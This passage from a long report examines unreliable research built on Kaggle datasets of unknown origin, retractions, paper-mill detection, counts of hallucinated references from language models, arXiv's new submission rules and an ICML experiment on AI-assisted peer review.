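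Such recommendations appeared in 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers, according to The Medical Republic. Eleven models had become computer or phone tools, and two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still open to the public when the article was published.

Gibson and colleagues found evidence of clinical use for three models. Retraction Watch describes three statements by developers about such use: that a hospital in Indonesia would use the model, that a model had successfully diagnosed a stroke, and that a team was deploying its model in a local heart clinic. Developers have an interest in making their work sound useful, and the statement about Indonesia describes only a plan. This evidence doesn't show how many patients the models affected or whether any were harmed. Caltech and the University of Southern California hold a medical device patent that cites one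 of the models, but the citation doesn't mean that the device uses the model. No policy document cited any of the studies.

The models spread further through review articles, 86 of which cited them. Barnett calls this a "laundering effect", because very few readers of a review go back to the original data. Some of the 86 may cite a model without endorsing it, or mention it only in passing. But review authors who overlook the shared source can mistake many analyses of one dataset for studies of many groups of patients. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* therefore records reuse of a dataset separately from independent replication.

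### Use as its own justification

Gibson and Barnett raised their concerns on PubPeer, a site where readers comment on published papers. Naeem Ramzan, the corresponding author of one of the stroke papers, answered by citing 25 other articles that had used the same table. Ramzan wrote that the table's continued presence in the literature indicated that "it remains a commonly accepted resource for experimental evaluation". The editors of *Scientific Reports* retracted the paper in April 2026 because its authors could not provide further information about the data's provenance or accuracy. All of the authors disagreed, according to the notice (Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026, *Retraction Note*).

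Prior use is evidence that a dataset is real only if researchers would have used it less had it been fake. They pick a Kaggle table because it is free, tidy and familiar, and this one would be all three even if the patients didn't exist. Agreement among 25 teams would be some evidence if each had contacted the hospital that collected the records, but they couldn't because the table doesn't name one.

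Popularity is a sensible reason to choose a dataset for comparing algorithms, but it gives no reason to believe a conclusion about stroke.

Criticism of a dataset can end up being used to justify it. In July 2026 a new preprint defended its use of the stroke table by calling it "widely adopted" and mentioning more than 100 research articles. That figure came from Barnett's work on the table's unreliability, as Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* points out. When *PLOS One* questioned the data in a paper on autism and faces, its authors replied that they had acted in good faith and followed what they considered "standard practice" in AI and computer science, according to the journal's retraction notice of December 2025. Judging by the number of papers, the practice may indeed be standard.

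Papers can also cite other papers instead of giving a dataset's origin. *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!* (Smut Clyde, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's polemic against paper mills, traces the records of 5,066 people whom a programme in Pakistan had supposedly tested for an inherited anaemia. Two papers from 2026 credited the records to two earlier papers. Neither earlier paper supplied the data, and one stated that the dataset was not public. Smut Clyde concludes that the whole series is fiction. The later teams might have obtained the records on request, but readers can't find any data by following the references.

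Datasets of unknown origin help fill a real shortage, because hospitals seldom release patient records. *Deep learning in acute ischemic stroke imaging*, a review from June 2026, describes private hospital datasets as the biggest obstacle to reproducing studies in its field, and lists Kaggle collections among the more accessible alternatives. Kaggle gives rankings and badges to people who upload popular datasets, and Barnett thinks they may put these on their CVs. These rewards give people a reason to upload data that others will download, whatever its origin.

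### Film stars and children's faces

Readers can spot problems in photographs more easily than in a table of numbers. One Kaggle collection had a folder named "droopy" that supposedly contained 1,024 images of different stroke patients. Barnett recognised George Clooney, Angelina Jolie, Daniel Craig and Sylvester Stallone, who appeared once as Rambo and once on the red carpet. These pictures often appeared in several copies. Other photographs showed infants, and many showed Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the facial nerve that can look like a stroke. According to Smut Clyde, the collection's creator had said that the pictures came from Google Images and were for an experiment in generating images.

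In December 2025 *Scientific Reports* published a paper on a model, trained partly on this collection, that was meant to detect strokes in real time and speed up treatment. Doctors would want such a tool to tell Bell's palsy from a stroke, but a model trained on pictures of Bell's palsy labelled as stroke will learn to confuse the two. Gibson found the paper among the first results when he searched Google Scholar for "Kaggle" and "stroke".

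The Transmitter traced the autism photographs to Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer who downloaded them in 2019 from websites about autism. The collection has more than 2,900 pictures, and half of the children are labelled as autistic. The diagnoses are unconfirmed, and Dorothy Bishop objected that the poses, expressions and lighting vary, which would make any real facial difference much harder to detect. This makes the accuracies of around 90% that researchers reported more suspicious. Their networks may have learned to recognise something about the websites or the cameras, and a random split would not expose this, because the test pictures come from the same sources as the training pictures.

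A Kaggle user objected that the children's families had not consented. Piosenka replied that all the images were public and asked what could be more ethical than fostering early detection. Gail Alvares, who studies autism at the Kids Research Institute Australia, considers the scientific question legitimate because a fetus's face and brain develop at around the same time. To answer it, researchers would need a large, tightly controlled set of photographs, given with consent, of children with and without a clinically confirmed diagnosis.

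Kaggle had removed the collection by May 2022 for violating its terms of service. Other people had already had the chance to copy it, and Piosenka put the files on Google Drive. Smut Clyde reports that one user's version grew to 3,374 images. The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cited some version of the collection, 25 of them in journals of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers.

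### What publishers and Kaggle have done

| Collection | The data | The papers |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke and diabetes tables | The stroke table was still online after July 2026; QUT's researchers want both tables removed | Seven retractions by July 10, 2026 |
| "Droopy" faces | Kaggle removed them by July 2026, for breach of copyright | *Scientific Reports* retracted its paper on June 29, 2026; at least two other papers from 2026 use the images |
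| Autism faces | Kaggle removed the original by 2022; two copies disappeared from the site in late 2025 | Springer Nature decided to retract 38; other publishers were still retracting papers in October 2026 |

Publishers have done more about the autism photographs than about other datasets of unknown origin. Springer Nature searched its own publications for every version of the collection, decided to retract 38 papers and planned to remove the text of all but one. Other publishers followed over the next year. In May 2026, *Frontiers in Psychology* retracted a paper against its authors' wishes, and *Frontiers in Robotics and AI* retracted one with its authors' agreement. In August, Wiley retracted a paper from *Healthcare Technology Letters* and blacked out the children's pictures. The 2021 study whose improved MobileNet had been 90.67% accurate was retracted on October 20 (Akter, Ali and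 colleagues (2026), *RETRACTED*). For a paper that used the enlarged copy, the journal *Heliyon* instead published an expression of concern, which warns readers without retracting the paper.

Seven of the 125 studies, about 6%, have been retracted over the stroke and diabetes tables. Barnett and Gibson want an expression of concern on all 125. Springer Nature, Elsevier and MDPI told Retraction Watch that they were investigating or would do so, but they published only about a quarter of the papers. New papers keep appearing. *A multi-modal data fusion and real-time monitoring on stroke risk prediction*, published in *PLOS One* in April 2026, uses the stroke table. Its data collection section gives the Kaggle address, a statistic on deaths from stroke and a description of the columns.

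Kaggle removed the "droopy" faces because of a copyright complaint, not because they were useless for medicine. Barnett had already told the company that they were "scientific nonsense", without success. He then matched four of the photographs to an old article in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*. The journal complained, and Kaggle took down the whole collection. The page now shows only an error message, so readers who look up the data behind an older paper can't find out what was wrong with it.

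A Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that synthetic data are "entirely legitimate" on the site, but that people should use these datasets to compare and develop methods, not as "primary evidence" in medicine. The spokesperson added that the stroke and diabetes tables do not violate the terms of service. Ben Van Calster, who helped develop the reporting guidelines, agrees that a repository can't control how people use its data, but thinks repositories should improve their documentation.

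Kaggle is right that synthetic data have proper uses. When researchers generate records from a known rule, they know the correct answer and can test whether a method recovers it. The stroke and diabetes tables can't be used this way because nobody knows what rule, if any, produced them. Nobody has confirmed that the records describe real patients, either. Synthetic data also need a label so that users can keep practice data apart from evidence. A Kaggle representative told Gibson that the company was working on ways to highlight synthetic data more clearly.

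Some researchers disclose that they don't know where their data came from and limit how they use it. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, from October 2026, states that it is unknown whether its 1,000 records come from real patients, a simulation or a mixture of the two, and uses them only to benchmark methods.

### What provenance can establish

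Readers can use a full provenance record to learn which people a result might apply to, what the labels mean, whether the participants consented and whom to ask about the data. Data without such a record may still be genuine. When *Scientific Reports* retracted another stroke paper in May 2026, its editors wrote only that nobody could confirm the table's "provenance and validity" (Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi (2026), *Retraction Note*). That was reason enough to retract it, because the paper made claims about patients and its authors were responsible for showing that those patients existed.

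A dataset's origin can also be partly documented. *A Compensatory-Topology and Relay-Gating Graph Network for multimodal stroke rehabilitation assessment*, from July 2026, uses public recordings of 128 people doing rehabilitation exercises. The repository names the university in Bangladesh whose review board approved the work, so a sceptical reader could write to the university. But the repository gives no verifiable approval number and no detailed account of how participants were recruited. The researchers therefore used the recordings as a benchmark and did not present them as a fully described group of stroke patients.

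Even perfect documentation of a dataset can't show whether a paper used the data as described. In August 2026 a journal asked Bishop to review a manuscript based on brain scans of 50 people that she had put online. The manuscript's description didn't match what she and her colleagues had done, according to Retraction Watch's *When open data are misused* (2026), and the journal rejected it. Another paper reported an analysis of brain-wave recordings from 80 participants, 40 of them autistic. Smut Clyde looked up the dataset it named and found recordings of two people. *Scientific Reports* retracted that paper in May 2026.

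*Our dataset does not contain EEG data* (Wolsink, 2026) describes three papers that tested ways of detecting deception from EEG, the electrical activity of the brain, partly on data that Lianne Wolsink and colleagues had published. The team had recorded skin conductance and breathing, but no EEG, yet the papers described several EEG channels. Wolsink wrote to the journal that had published two of the papers. The editor replied within an hour, and the editorial board decided within three days to retract both. Wolsink has no experience in machine learning and at first attributed the oddities to that, but comparing the papers' description of the data with the data themselves was enough to show that the description was wrong.

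## How many such papers there are, and what the counts show

Wolsink could recognise three bad papers because she knew her own data. Nobody can check a whole literature that way, so researchers study how common unreliable papers are by counting things a computer can find: submissions, papers in excess of a forecast, abstracts worded like those of retracted papers, and references to works that don't exist. None of these is a count of templated machine-learning papers, and much of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields.

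### Submissions

arXiv, the main preprint site for computing, physics and mathematics, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, Gault (2026) reports for the news site 404 Media. The first doubling took eight years, at about 10% growth a year. The second took two years, at about 40% a year. Submissions in computer science have grown sixfold, though the article leaves unclear over what period.

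People may be submitting even more than this, because arXiv's chart *Monthly Submissions* (2026) appears to leave out manuscripts that moderators rejected. Its running total of submissions, plus the articles arXiv took over from elsewhere, exactly equals the number of articles readers can open. If the September figures come from the same chart, they leave out rejected manuscripts too.

Machine-learning researchers send much of their work to conferences, which review full papers as journals do. One of the largest, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), received 11,603 submissions for 2025 and 19,525 for 2026 (ICLR, 2026). The figure for 2027 comes from a social media post, not from the organisers. In October 2026, Hiemstra (2026) put it at 60,000 and attached a screenshot of another post, which claimed that the conference had received more submissions than in all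 earlier years combined. The screenshot includes the number 55,972, probably the total for those years, so the two claims would be consistent. If they are right, submissions tripled in a year, even though ICLR had just limited each author to 20 papers and each newcomer to one.

Between 2025 and 2026 the conference's submissions grew by 68% and its reviewers by 18%, which left more work for each reviewer. These counts don't measure how good the papers are. The conference accepted 1,653 more papers in 2026 than the year before, about one for every five extra submissions. The extra submissions may have included many good papers, or the organisers may have accepted more because more came in.

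Submission counts also include some manuscripts more than once. Authors withdrew 5,042 of the 19,525 submissions for 2026, according to a retrospective by ICLR (2026), and they can send the same papers to the next conference, which will count them again. Paper mills sometimes submit one manuscript to several journals at once. Counts also rise when honest groups produce papers faster by letting AI write their code.

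arXiv itself is in little doubt that much of the increase is poor. It told of more "thin papers of narrow scope", more cases of several papers cut from one study, and more dense, AI-written text. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, blamed a relatively small proportion of authors who submit a large number of low-quality papers. Moderators are well placed to judge this, but it is an impression and not a measurement, and arXiv gave it while defending a new limit on submissions.

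### More papers than the trend predicts

A rise in papers is more informative when it is confined to one recipe. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched two databases for papers based on NHANES, the open US health survey. The titles had to contain the survey's name, a word for association or correlation, and either "cross-sectional" or "population". The team then read the titles and abstracts and kept only the papers that linked a single factor to a health condition.

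Researchers found 341 such papers published from January 2014 to October 9, 2024. Journals published about 4 a year through 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 by October 9. Papers that mention biobanks, which hold similar health data, also became more common, but not nearly fast enough to explain the jump.

The search misses papers with less formulaic titles, and a new fashion in titles could account for part of the rise. But a broader search also shows an increase. A plain search for "NHANES" in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, finds 4,926 papers from 2023 and 7,876 from 2024. The 341 papers appeared in 147 journals, so many editors will have seen only one or two and had no reason to notice a pattern. Other editors noticed quickly, and *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) mentions reports that similar manuscripts have overwhelmed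 some journals.

Suchak and colleagues also tested how reliable the papers' findings were. Depression was the most common condition, with 28 papers that each reported a statistically significant link between it and one factor, such as vitamin D or dental health. A result usually counts as significant if its p-value, the probability of seeing a link at least that strong when none exists, is below 0.05. A researcher who tested 28 factors would have to apply a stricter standard, because some would pass by luck, but nobody applies that standard when 28 teams test one factor each.

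Suchak and colleagues applied it afterwards, using the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. It ranks the *m* results from the smallest p-value to the largest and gives the result at rank *k* an adjusted value of

adjusted p = p × m × c(m) / k, where c(m) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

Each result takes the lowest adjusted value among its own and those further down the ranking. With 28 results, c(m) is 3.93. The link between depression and inflammatory bowel disease ranks thirteenth, with a p-value of 0.002, so its adjusted value is 0.002 × 28 × 3.93/13 = 0.017, and it passes. The next two results both have p-values of 0.008 and adjusted values of 0.059, so they fail. In total, 13 of the 28 links pass. Of the two papers on physical activity, one passes and the other fails.

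A link that fails this test may still be real, and Suchak and colleagues say that many of the links that passed are of interest. The test could also be too lenient, because the number 28 covers only published findings. Nobody knows how many other factors people tested against depression without publishing the result. Fewer links would pass with a larger *m*.

Authors can also try several versions of one analysis. Of 14 papers on a particular index of inflammation, 10 used only part of the available survey years. Two of the 14 linked the index to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the data ran from 1999 to 2020. There can be good reasons to drop some years. But each choice of years tried is another chance to get a good result by luck, just as the best of ten equal models looks better than the rest by luck, and a reader can't see how many choices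 were tried.

Spick and colleagues extended the count from one dataset to 36. For each, they used an ARIMA time-series model to predict how many papers would have appeared if earlier trends had continued. Nine datasets showed a jump in papers above the forecast, along with other signs of mass production, such as more formulaic titles and a change in where the authors worked. The nine include NHANES, UK Biobank, the US register of drug side effects, and MIMIC, a collection of hospital records popular in machine learning.

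Researchers published 23,005 papers on these nine datasets in 2025, three times as many as in 2022. That is 11,577 more than the forecast of 11,428, which already allowed for growth of about 49% over the three years. A general boom in research on open data probably doesn't explain the excess, because it should also have raised the counts for the other 27 datasets, which did not show the same pattern.

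But the excess is not a count of bad papers. Some of the additional papers will be sound, and some of the 11,428 expected ones may be templated, since people were already using recipes before 2022. A dataset can also attract more users because its owners have added something useful to it.

The large majority of the 341 NHANES papers calculated an odds ratio, which compares the odds of having an illness between people who differ in one factor, after adjusting for things like age and smoking. This isn't machine learning. No model has to predict anything, and there is no test set to leak. These papers resemble templated machine-learning papers only in how easily they can be produced from free data and ready-made code. The NHANES counts show how quickly papers can multiply under those conditions, but they can't be used to work out how many machine-learning papers there are.

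### Papers that resemble retracted ones

Paper mills reuse sentences, so some of their products should be recognisable by their wording. Scancar and colleagues built their classifier for cancer papers on this idea. Using only the title and abstract, it estimates the probability that each sentence comes from a paper-mill product, then averages the probabilities. They ran it on 2,647,471 cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024, and it flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%. The flagged share grew from around 1% a year in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. In 2022 it exceeded 10% even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor, which is based on how often other papers cite a journal.

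That 9.87% is not the share of papers that come from mills, because the model makes mistakes in both directions. In both rounds of testing it caught 87% of the paper-mill papers. It correctly cleared 96% of the presumed genuine papers in the first round and 99% in the second. These rates are its sensitivity and specificity, and they determine how many papers it will flag:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

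Solving this for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

At a specificity of 96%, the estimated share of papers from mills is (0.0987 − 0.04)/0.83, or 7.1%. At 99%, it is 10.3%. The reliability of a single flag varies much more. Scancar and colleagues calculate that if 10% of cancer papers come from mills, about 30% of the flags are false at 96% specificity. At 99%, only about 9% are false.

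If the model's specificity were 90%, the estimate would be useless, because the model would flag about 10% of papers even if none came from paper mills. Its specificity could be that low in practice, because honest but routine papers from ordinary hospitals may look more like mill papers than the elite and Nordic papers in the tests did. The model flagged only 2% of American cancer papers, so it wrongly flagged at most 2% of them. It flagged 36% of Chinese papers, and similar reasoning can't establish how many of those flags are correct.

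The model's misses are weak evidence that it isn't biased against Chinese writing, though Scancar and colleagues find them somewhat reassuring. Of the paper-mill papers that it failed to flag, 90% had first authors in China, compared with 47% of all the papers used for validation. But half of the validation papers were presumed genuine, and given where those came from, very few can have had first authors in China. About nine in ten of the paper-mill papers must therefore have had first authors there, so a model that missed paper-mill papers at random would also produce a figure of about 90%.

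Better evidence for the model comes from 873 cancer papers that earlier studies had listed as having wrong or unverifiable gene sequences or cell lines, which are common faults in mill products. The model flagged 72% of these papers without any information about the faults, so the wording it flags and these faults tend to occur together. But the model was trained on the vocabulary of cancer research, and somebody would have to train another one to screen papers on stroke prediction or crop yields.

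Which papers the model flags also depends on which publishers have retracted paper-mill papers. After Wiley bought the publisher Hindawi, it retracted nearly 11,000 suspected paper-mill papers and closed 19 journals within two years, and Hindawi's papers became the largest group among the retracted papers used to train the model. Hindawi also retracted an applied machine-learning paper, the study that purported to predict autism diagnoses. A retraction count reflects how hard a publisher has looked, so a publisher with no retractions may have published no paper-mill papers or may not have checked for them.

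Advertisements are more direct evidence because they connect a particular title with a sale. *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin, who also worked on the study of asking prices, found that many papers submitted to scientific conferences had earlier been offered for sale by paper mills. The article gives no number. Any count made by matching advertisements to papers would be a minimum, because mills don't advertise everything in public.

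Estimates of the total still vary widely. Scancar and colleagues cite an estimate that 3% of papers in biology and medicine come from paper mills, and reports from journals that mills account for 2% to 46% of submissions. A journal that has accepted such papers probably attracts more of them, so one journal's rate is very weak evidence of another's.

### References to works that don't exist

Whether a paper came from a mill is a matter of inference. Whether a cited work exists is a matter of fact, and one that a program can look up. A hallucinated reference is a citation, invented by a language model, to a work that does not exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for such references among 111 million citations in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, from bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints in biology and the social sciences, and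 from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, picked out the references that were probably not to academic works at all. Setting these aside left 2.33% unmatched.
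3. They extracted the remaining titles again, since many had come out garbled, and repeated the search. This left 1.54%.
4. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar. A reference passed if Google Scholar returned a clear match or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

The references that failed all four steps are not all inventions. Some are to obscure works that no catalogue lists, and some contain formatting errors. People made such errors long before ChatGPT, and the unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore took that earlier level as the normal error rate and counted only the increase:

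hallucinated references ≈ (unmatched share now − unmatched share before 2023) × number of references

The increase, estimated with a regression, had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv by August 2025, or 3,353 references that month.

| Collection | Increase in unmatched share by August 2025 | Hallucinated references that month | Rise in papers with up to 10% unmatched | Rise in papers with 50% or more unmatched |
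|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 3.6 points | 0.10 points |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 1.5 points | 0.17 points |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 7.4 points | 2.0 points |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 1.4 points | 0.02 points |

The projected total for 2025 is 146,932. The data end in August, so the projection assumes that the trends continued until December, and its last few digits are not meaningful. Almost two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, whose articles have been published in journals.

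The method estimates the total number of hallucinated references but can't identify individual ones. The estimate is right if ordinary errors stayed as common as they were before 2023. Several findings support attributing the rise to language models. The rise became steepest in mid-2024, as AI literature-search tools were spreading. Fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing have more unmatched references, with a correlation of 0.44 across arXiv's subfields, and the same holds for individual papers. Computer science and the social sciences have especially high rates.

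Zhao and colleagues have good reasons to think their estimate is too low. They checked only titles, so a real title with invented authors passes. If several authors copy the same hallucinated reference, Google Scholar may list it as a cited work, and the last step of the procedure will then accept it. These phantom entries have multiplied since 2024, so the measure becomes less sensitive as the problem grows. The audit also can't detect citations to real papers that don't support the claim, which Zhao and colleagues consider a more common error.

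#### Many papers with a few each

The last two columns of the table show that unmatched references are spread thinly across many papers, so they probably aren't the work of a few reckless people. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references rose 35 times as much as the share in which at least half were unmatched. Researchers probably asked a language model for some references, received a mixture of real and invented ones, and didn't check them all. In experiments published from 2023 to 2025, between 20% and 91% of the references that language models supplied were fabricated, depending on the model and the task.

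This is compatible with Dietterich's view that a small proportion of authors is to blame. Zhao and colleagues looked at how hallucinated references are distributed among papers, not people, and a small group that submits very often could account for many lightly affected papers. But Zhao and colleagues reject the idea that an editor can solve the problem by removing the obviously fake manuscripts.

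One hallucinated reference is therefore weak evidence about a paper's result. It shows that nobody checked that entry in the bibliography and gives readers reason to wonder what else went unchecked, but the experiment may be fine. A templated paper with leaked test data can also have a perfect reference list, and most such papers probably do, given how small these percentages are.

#### What gets through

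Moderators and journals stop only a minority of hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, and found hallucinated references at 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators don't set out to audit bibliographies, but they tend to reject papers with more of these references. They reject too few to make much difference, though, and an estimated 78.8% of the nonexistent references still appear on arXiv.

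Journals did no better. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. The real figure could be somewhat lower if some of these are ordinary errors in citing real works, which editors have no reason to remove. A journal's prestige offers limited protection. In PubMed Central, the rate was markedly lower in the most influential tenth of journals and markedly higher in the least influential tenth, but in the broad middle it varied between 0.11% and 0.24% with no clear pattern.

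#### A count by hand

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, took the slower route of checking suspicious references individually. They collected all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing, including their workshops. For references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv, they compared the title with catalogue entries using

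similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer title)

where *d* is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other. References with no match of at least 0.9 went to a person, who searched the web. That person counted a reference as hallucinated only if the work could not be found, or if a similar one differed in at least two particulars, such as authors and venue.

Twenty papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%) had confirmed hallucinated references. The rate reached 3.7% at EMNLP 2025, the latest of the six meetings. More than 100 of the affected papers there were in the main conference or its companion volume. These numbers are a minimum, because the search covered only certain references and doubtful cases were decided in the authors' favor.

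The program flagged 2,950 papers, but the hand check found a hallucinated reference in only 295 of them. The program was right about 5% of the time when it flagged one reference in a paper, and about 61% of the time when it flagged four. Without the hand check, Sakai and colleagues would have reported that the share of affected papers rose from 14% to 18%, which would have greatly overstated the share and greatly understated its growth. Zhao and colleagues avoid the same problem by subtracting the old error rate.

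The percentages from the two studies are not comparable, because one is a share of references and the other a share of papers. But both studies found a steep recent rise, using different methods on largely different papers, so neither rise is likely to be an artefact of the matching.

The conference papers were written by researchers who study language models, so ignorance of the problem can't fully explain the hallucinated references. Sakai and colleagues caution that an author may have copied an incorrect entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using AI, and they advise against punishing authors for a hallucinated reference alone.

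### More papers and better prose

In the same audit, Zhao and colleagues compared last authors whose papers had unmatched references with last authors on other papers from the same field and time. Before 2023, the first group had published 62% less than the second on arXiv and 73% less on SSRN. By 2025, the first group's output had grown 1.9-fold on arXiv and 3.1-fold on SSRN relative to the second's, which largely closed the gap.

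Language models may well have helped them, but some of this growth would have happened anyway. The comparison matched papers by field and date but not by their authors' career stage. Someone who started a doctorate in 2022 had few papers before 2023 and would have caught up a little whatever tools they used.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied the effect on output more directly in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (*Science*, 2025). They found that researchers who adopt language models produce more manuscripts, and that polished, complex writing is becoming a less reliable sign of a paper's quality. Four of the six authors later worked on the reference audit, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

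Clear academic prose is no longer a good sign of careful research, because a language model can produce it in seconds whatever the state of the research. Writing it used to take skill and many hours, and people who put in that effort had often been careful with the research too. An editor with 50 manuscripts and one afternoon could therefore use the writing to decide which to read first.

Some of the easiest ways of spotting bad papers depended on bad writing. The garbled synonyms that exposed two of the bug-prediction papers came from crude rewording software that nobody needs any more. Screens that rely on familiar wording may also be becoming less effective. The number of cancer papers flagged by Scancar and colleagues' model peaked in 2022 and then declined slightly. They suggest that publishers' countermeasures may have worked, that PubMed may not yet have listed all recent papers, or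 that paper mills may have used AI to switch to new templates. In the last case, the decline would mean only that the model was failing to detect the new templates.

Judging research by its English was always unfair to people writing in a second language, including many careful scientists. Kusumegi and colleagues found that language models lower this language barrier, and Sakai and colleagues, who work in Japan, count better translation and grammar among the real benefits of AI for non-native speakers. An editor who distrusts fluent prose because a machine may have written it would take that benefit away.

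This also complicates the national figures. On the nine affected health datasets, output from China grew 4.2-fold between 2022 and 2025, compared with 1.9-fold elsewhere. Part of the difference could come from honest researchers for whom writing in English had been the main obstacle. Authors at Chinese institutions also led 292 of the 316 NHANES papers that appeared from 2021 to 2024, but help with English doesn't explain why so many teams tested one factor at a time in the same American survey.

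## What moderators, reviewers and AI checkers catch

arXiv does not referee the papers it hosts. Volunteer moderators who know the subject look over the submissions, and as the monthly total doubled in two years, arXiv added four rules to reduce their load. None of the rules involves checking a result. Reviewers at conferences and journals do judge results, often now with help from a language model, and several research teams have measured how many errors such a model finds on its own.

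### Four new rules at arXiv

In October 2025 arXiv began requiring documentation of peer review for computer-science review articles and position papers. Slashdot (2025), where a reader quoted the wording, reported the change as a response to AI-generated spam. A review article summarises other people's work and a position paper argues for a view, so a language model can write either one without anybody running an experiment. The rule doesn't cover templated machine-learning papers, which do report experiments.

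Since January 21, 2026, people who have never posted on arXiv have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field. An email address at a reputable institution used to be enough, Library Learning Space (2026) reports. Ralph Wijers, an Amsterdam astronomer who chaired arXiv's editorial council at the time, said that arXiv wanted to clamp down on a growing number of fraudulent submissions. The rule may hinder honest newcomers more than paper mills, because a mill that sells places on author lists needs only one customer who has posted before. A doctoral student whose supervisor posts on arXiv can ask the supervisor for an endorsement, but someone at a university where nobody posts there has to persuade a stranger.

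In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit a language model's output without checking it. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026). This evidence includes hallucinated references and remarks from the model to the author, such as a note to replace a table's illustrative data with real numbers. Thomas Dietterich of arXiv said in a statement quoted by 404 Media that if the authors didn't check the output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". After the ban, their new submissions must meet a further requirement.

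That reasoning works better for a moderator, who has little time for each manuscript, than for a reader who wants to know whether one result holds. A leftover note saying that the data is illustrative is strong evidence against a result, because the numbers in the table may be invented, but a single hallucinated reference is only weak evidence against the experiment.

Critics have mostly questioned enforcement. Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that arXiv may be unable to enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education. In Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026), one of them raised the same doubt about falsified, plagiarised and nonsensical manuscripts, and noted that arXiv's stated mission is to share papers quickly and freely, not to check their quality. Before the ban, most nonexistent references were getting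 past the moderators. The ban also does not affect an author who looks up every reference and deletes the model's remarks, however poor the experiment.

The broadest rule took effect on October 1, 2026, and limits each person to two arXiv submissions a month, in any field. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), Boboris explains on arXiv's behalf that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and moderators restricted the few people who far exceeded it. AI tools have removed that limit, and September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the new rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what good practice looks like.

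A rejected manuscript still uses up one of the two places because moderators have spent time on it, 闻乐 (2026) reported for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. A rule dating from 2024 also still limits each person to three active submissions at once. The new limit applies equally to fields that have contributed little to the surge. Between 2024 and 2026, submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold, while those to the other categories roughly doubled.

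Prolific authors object that their output has an innocent explanation. But the submission limit probably affects a large honest group less than it first appears, because it applies only to the person who submits, not to every listed author. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects big collaborations to get around the limit by taking turns submitting. A paper mill with many customers can do the same.

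The limit of two papers a month per submitter has had no obvious effect so far. arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), compared with 40,363 in September. October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by less than 1%, from 1,345 to about 1,355. Growth over the past two years, about 40% a year, works out to nearly 3% a month. The difference is far too small to attribute to the limit after one month. The limit is also generous, since 21,000 submitters could produce October's total without exceeding it.

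An established author whose test data leaked into training can follow all four rules by checking the references, deleting the language model's remarks and submitting at most one other paper that month.

### What happens when reviewers use AI

Reviewers have more time than moderators and a duty to judge the work. Many now use a language model for part of the job, and conferences disagree about whether to allow it. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested two policies on its reviewers in 2026, when it received 24,661 papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment.

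The conservative policy banned any use of language models in reviewing. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper, look into related work and polish their own text, but not to find strengths and weaknesses or draft the review. Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and did so for 7,041 main-track papers. The organisers then moved a random 10% of the other 16,877 papers to the conservative policy. Because the selection was random, any consistent difference between the papers that moved and those that stayed under the permissive policy should come from the policy.

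| | Moved to the ban (1,686 papers) | Limited AI use allowed (15,191 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean confidence of reviewers, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Mean length of a review | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |

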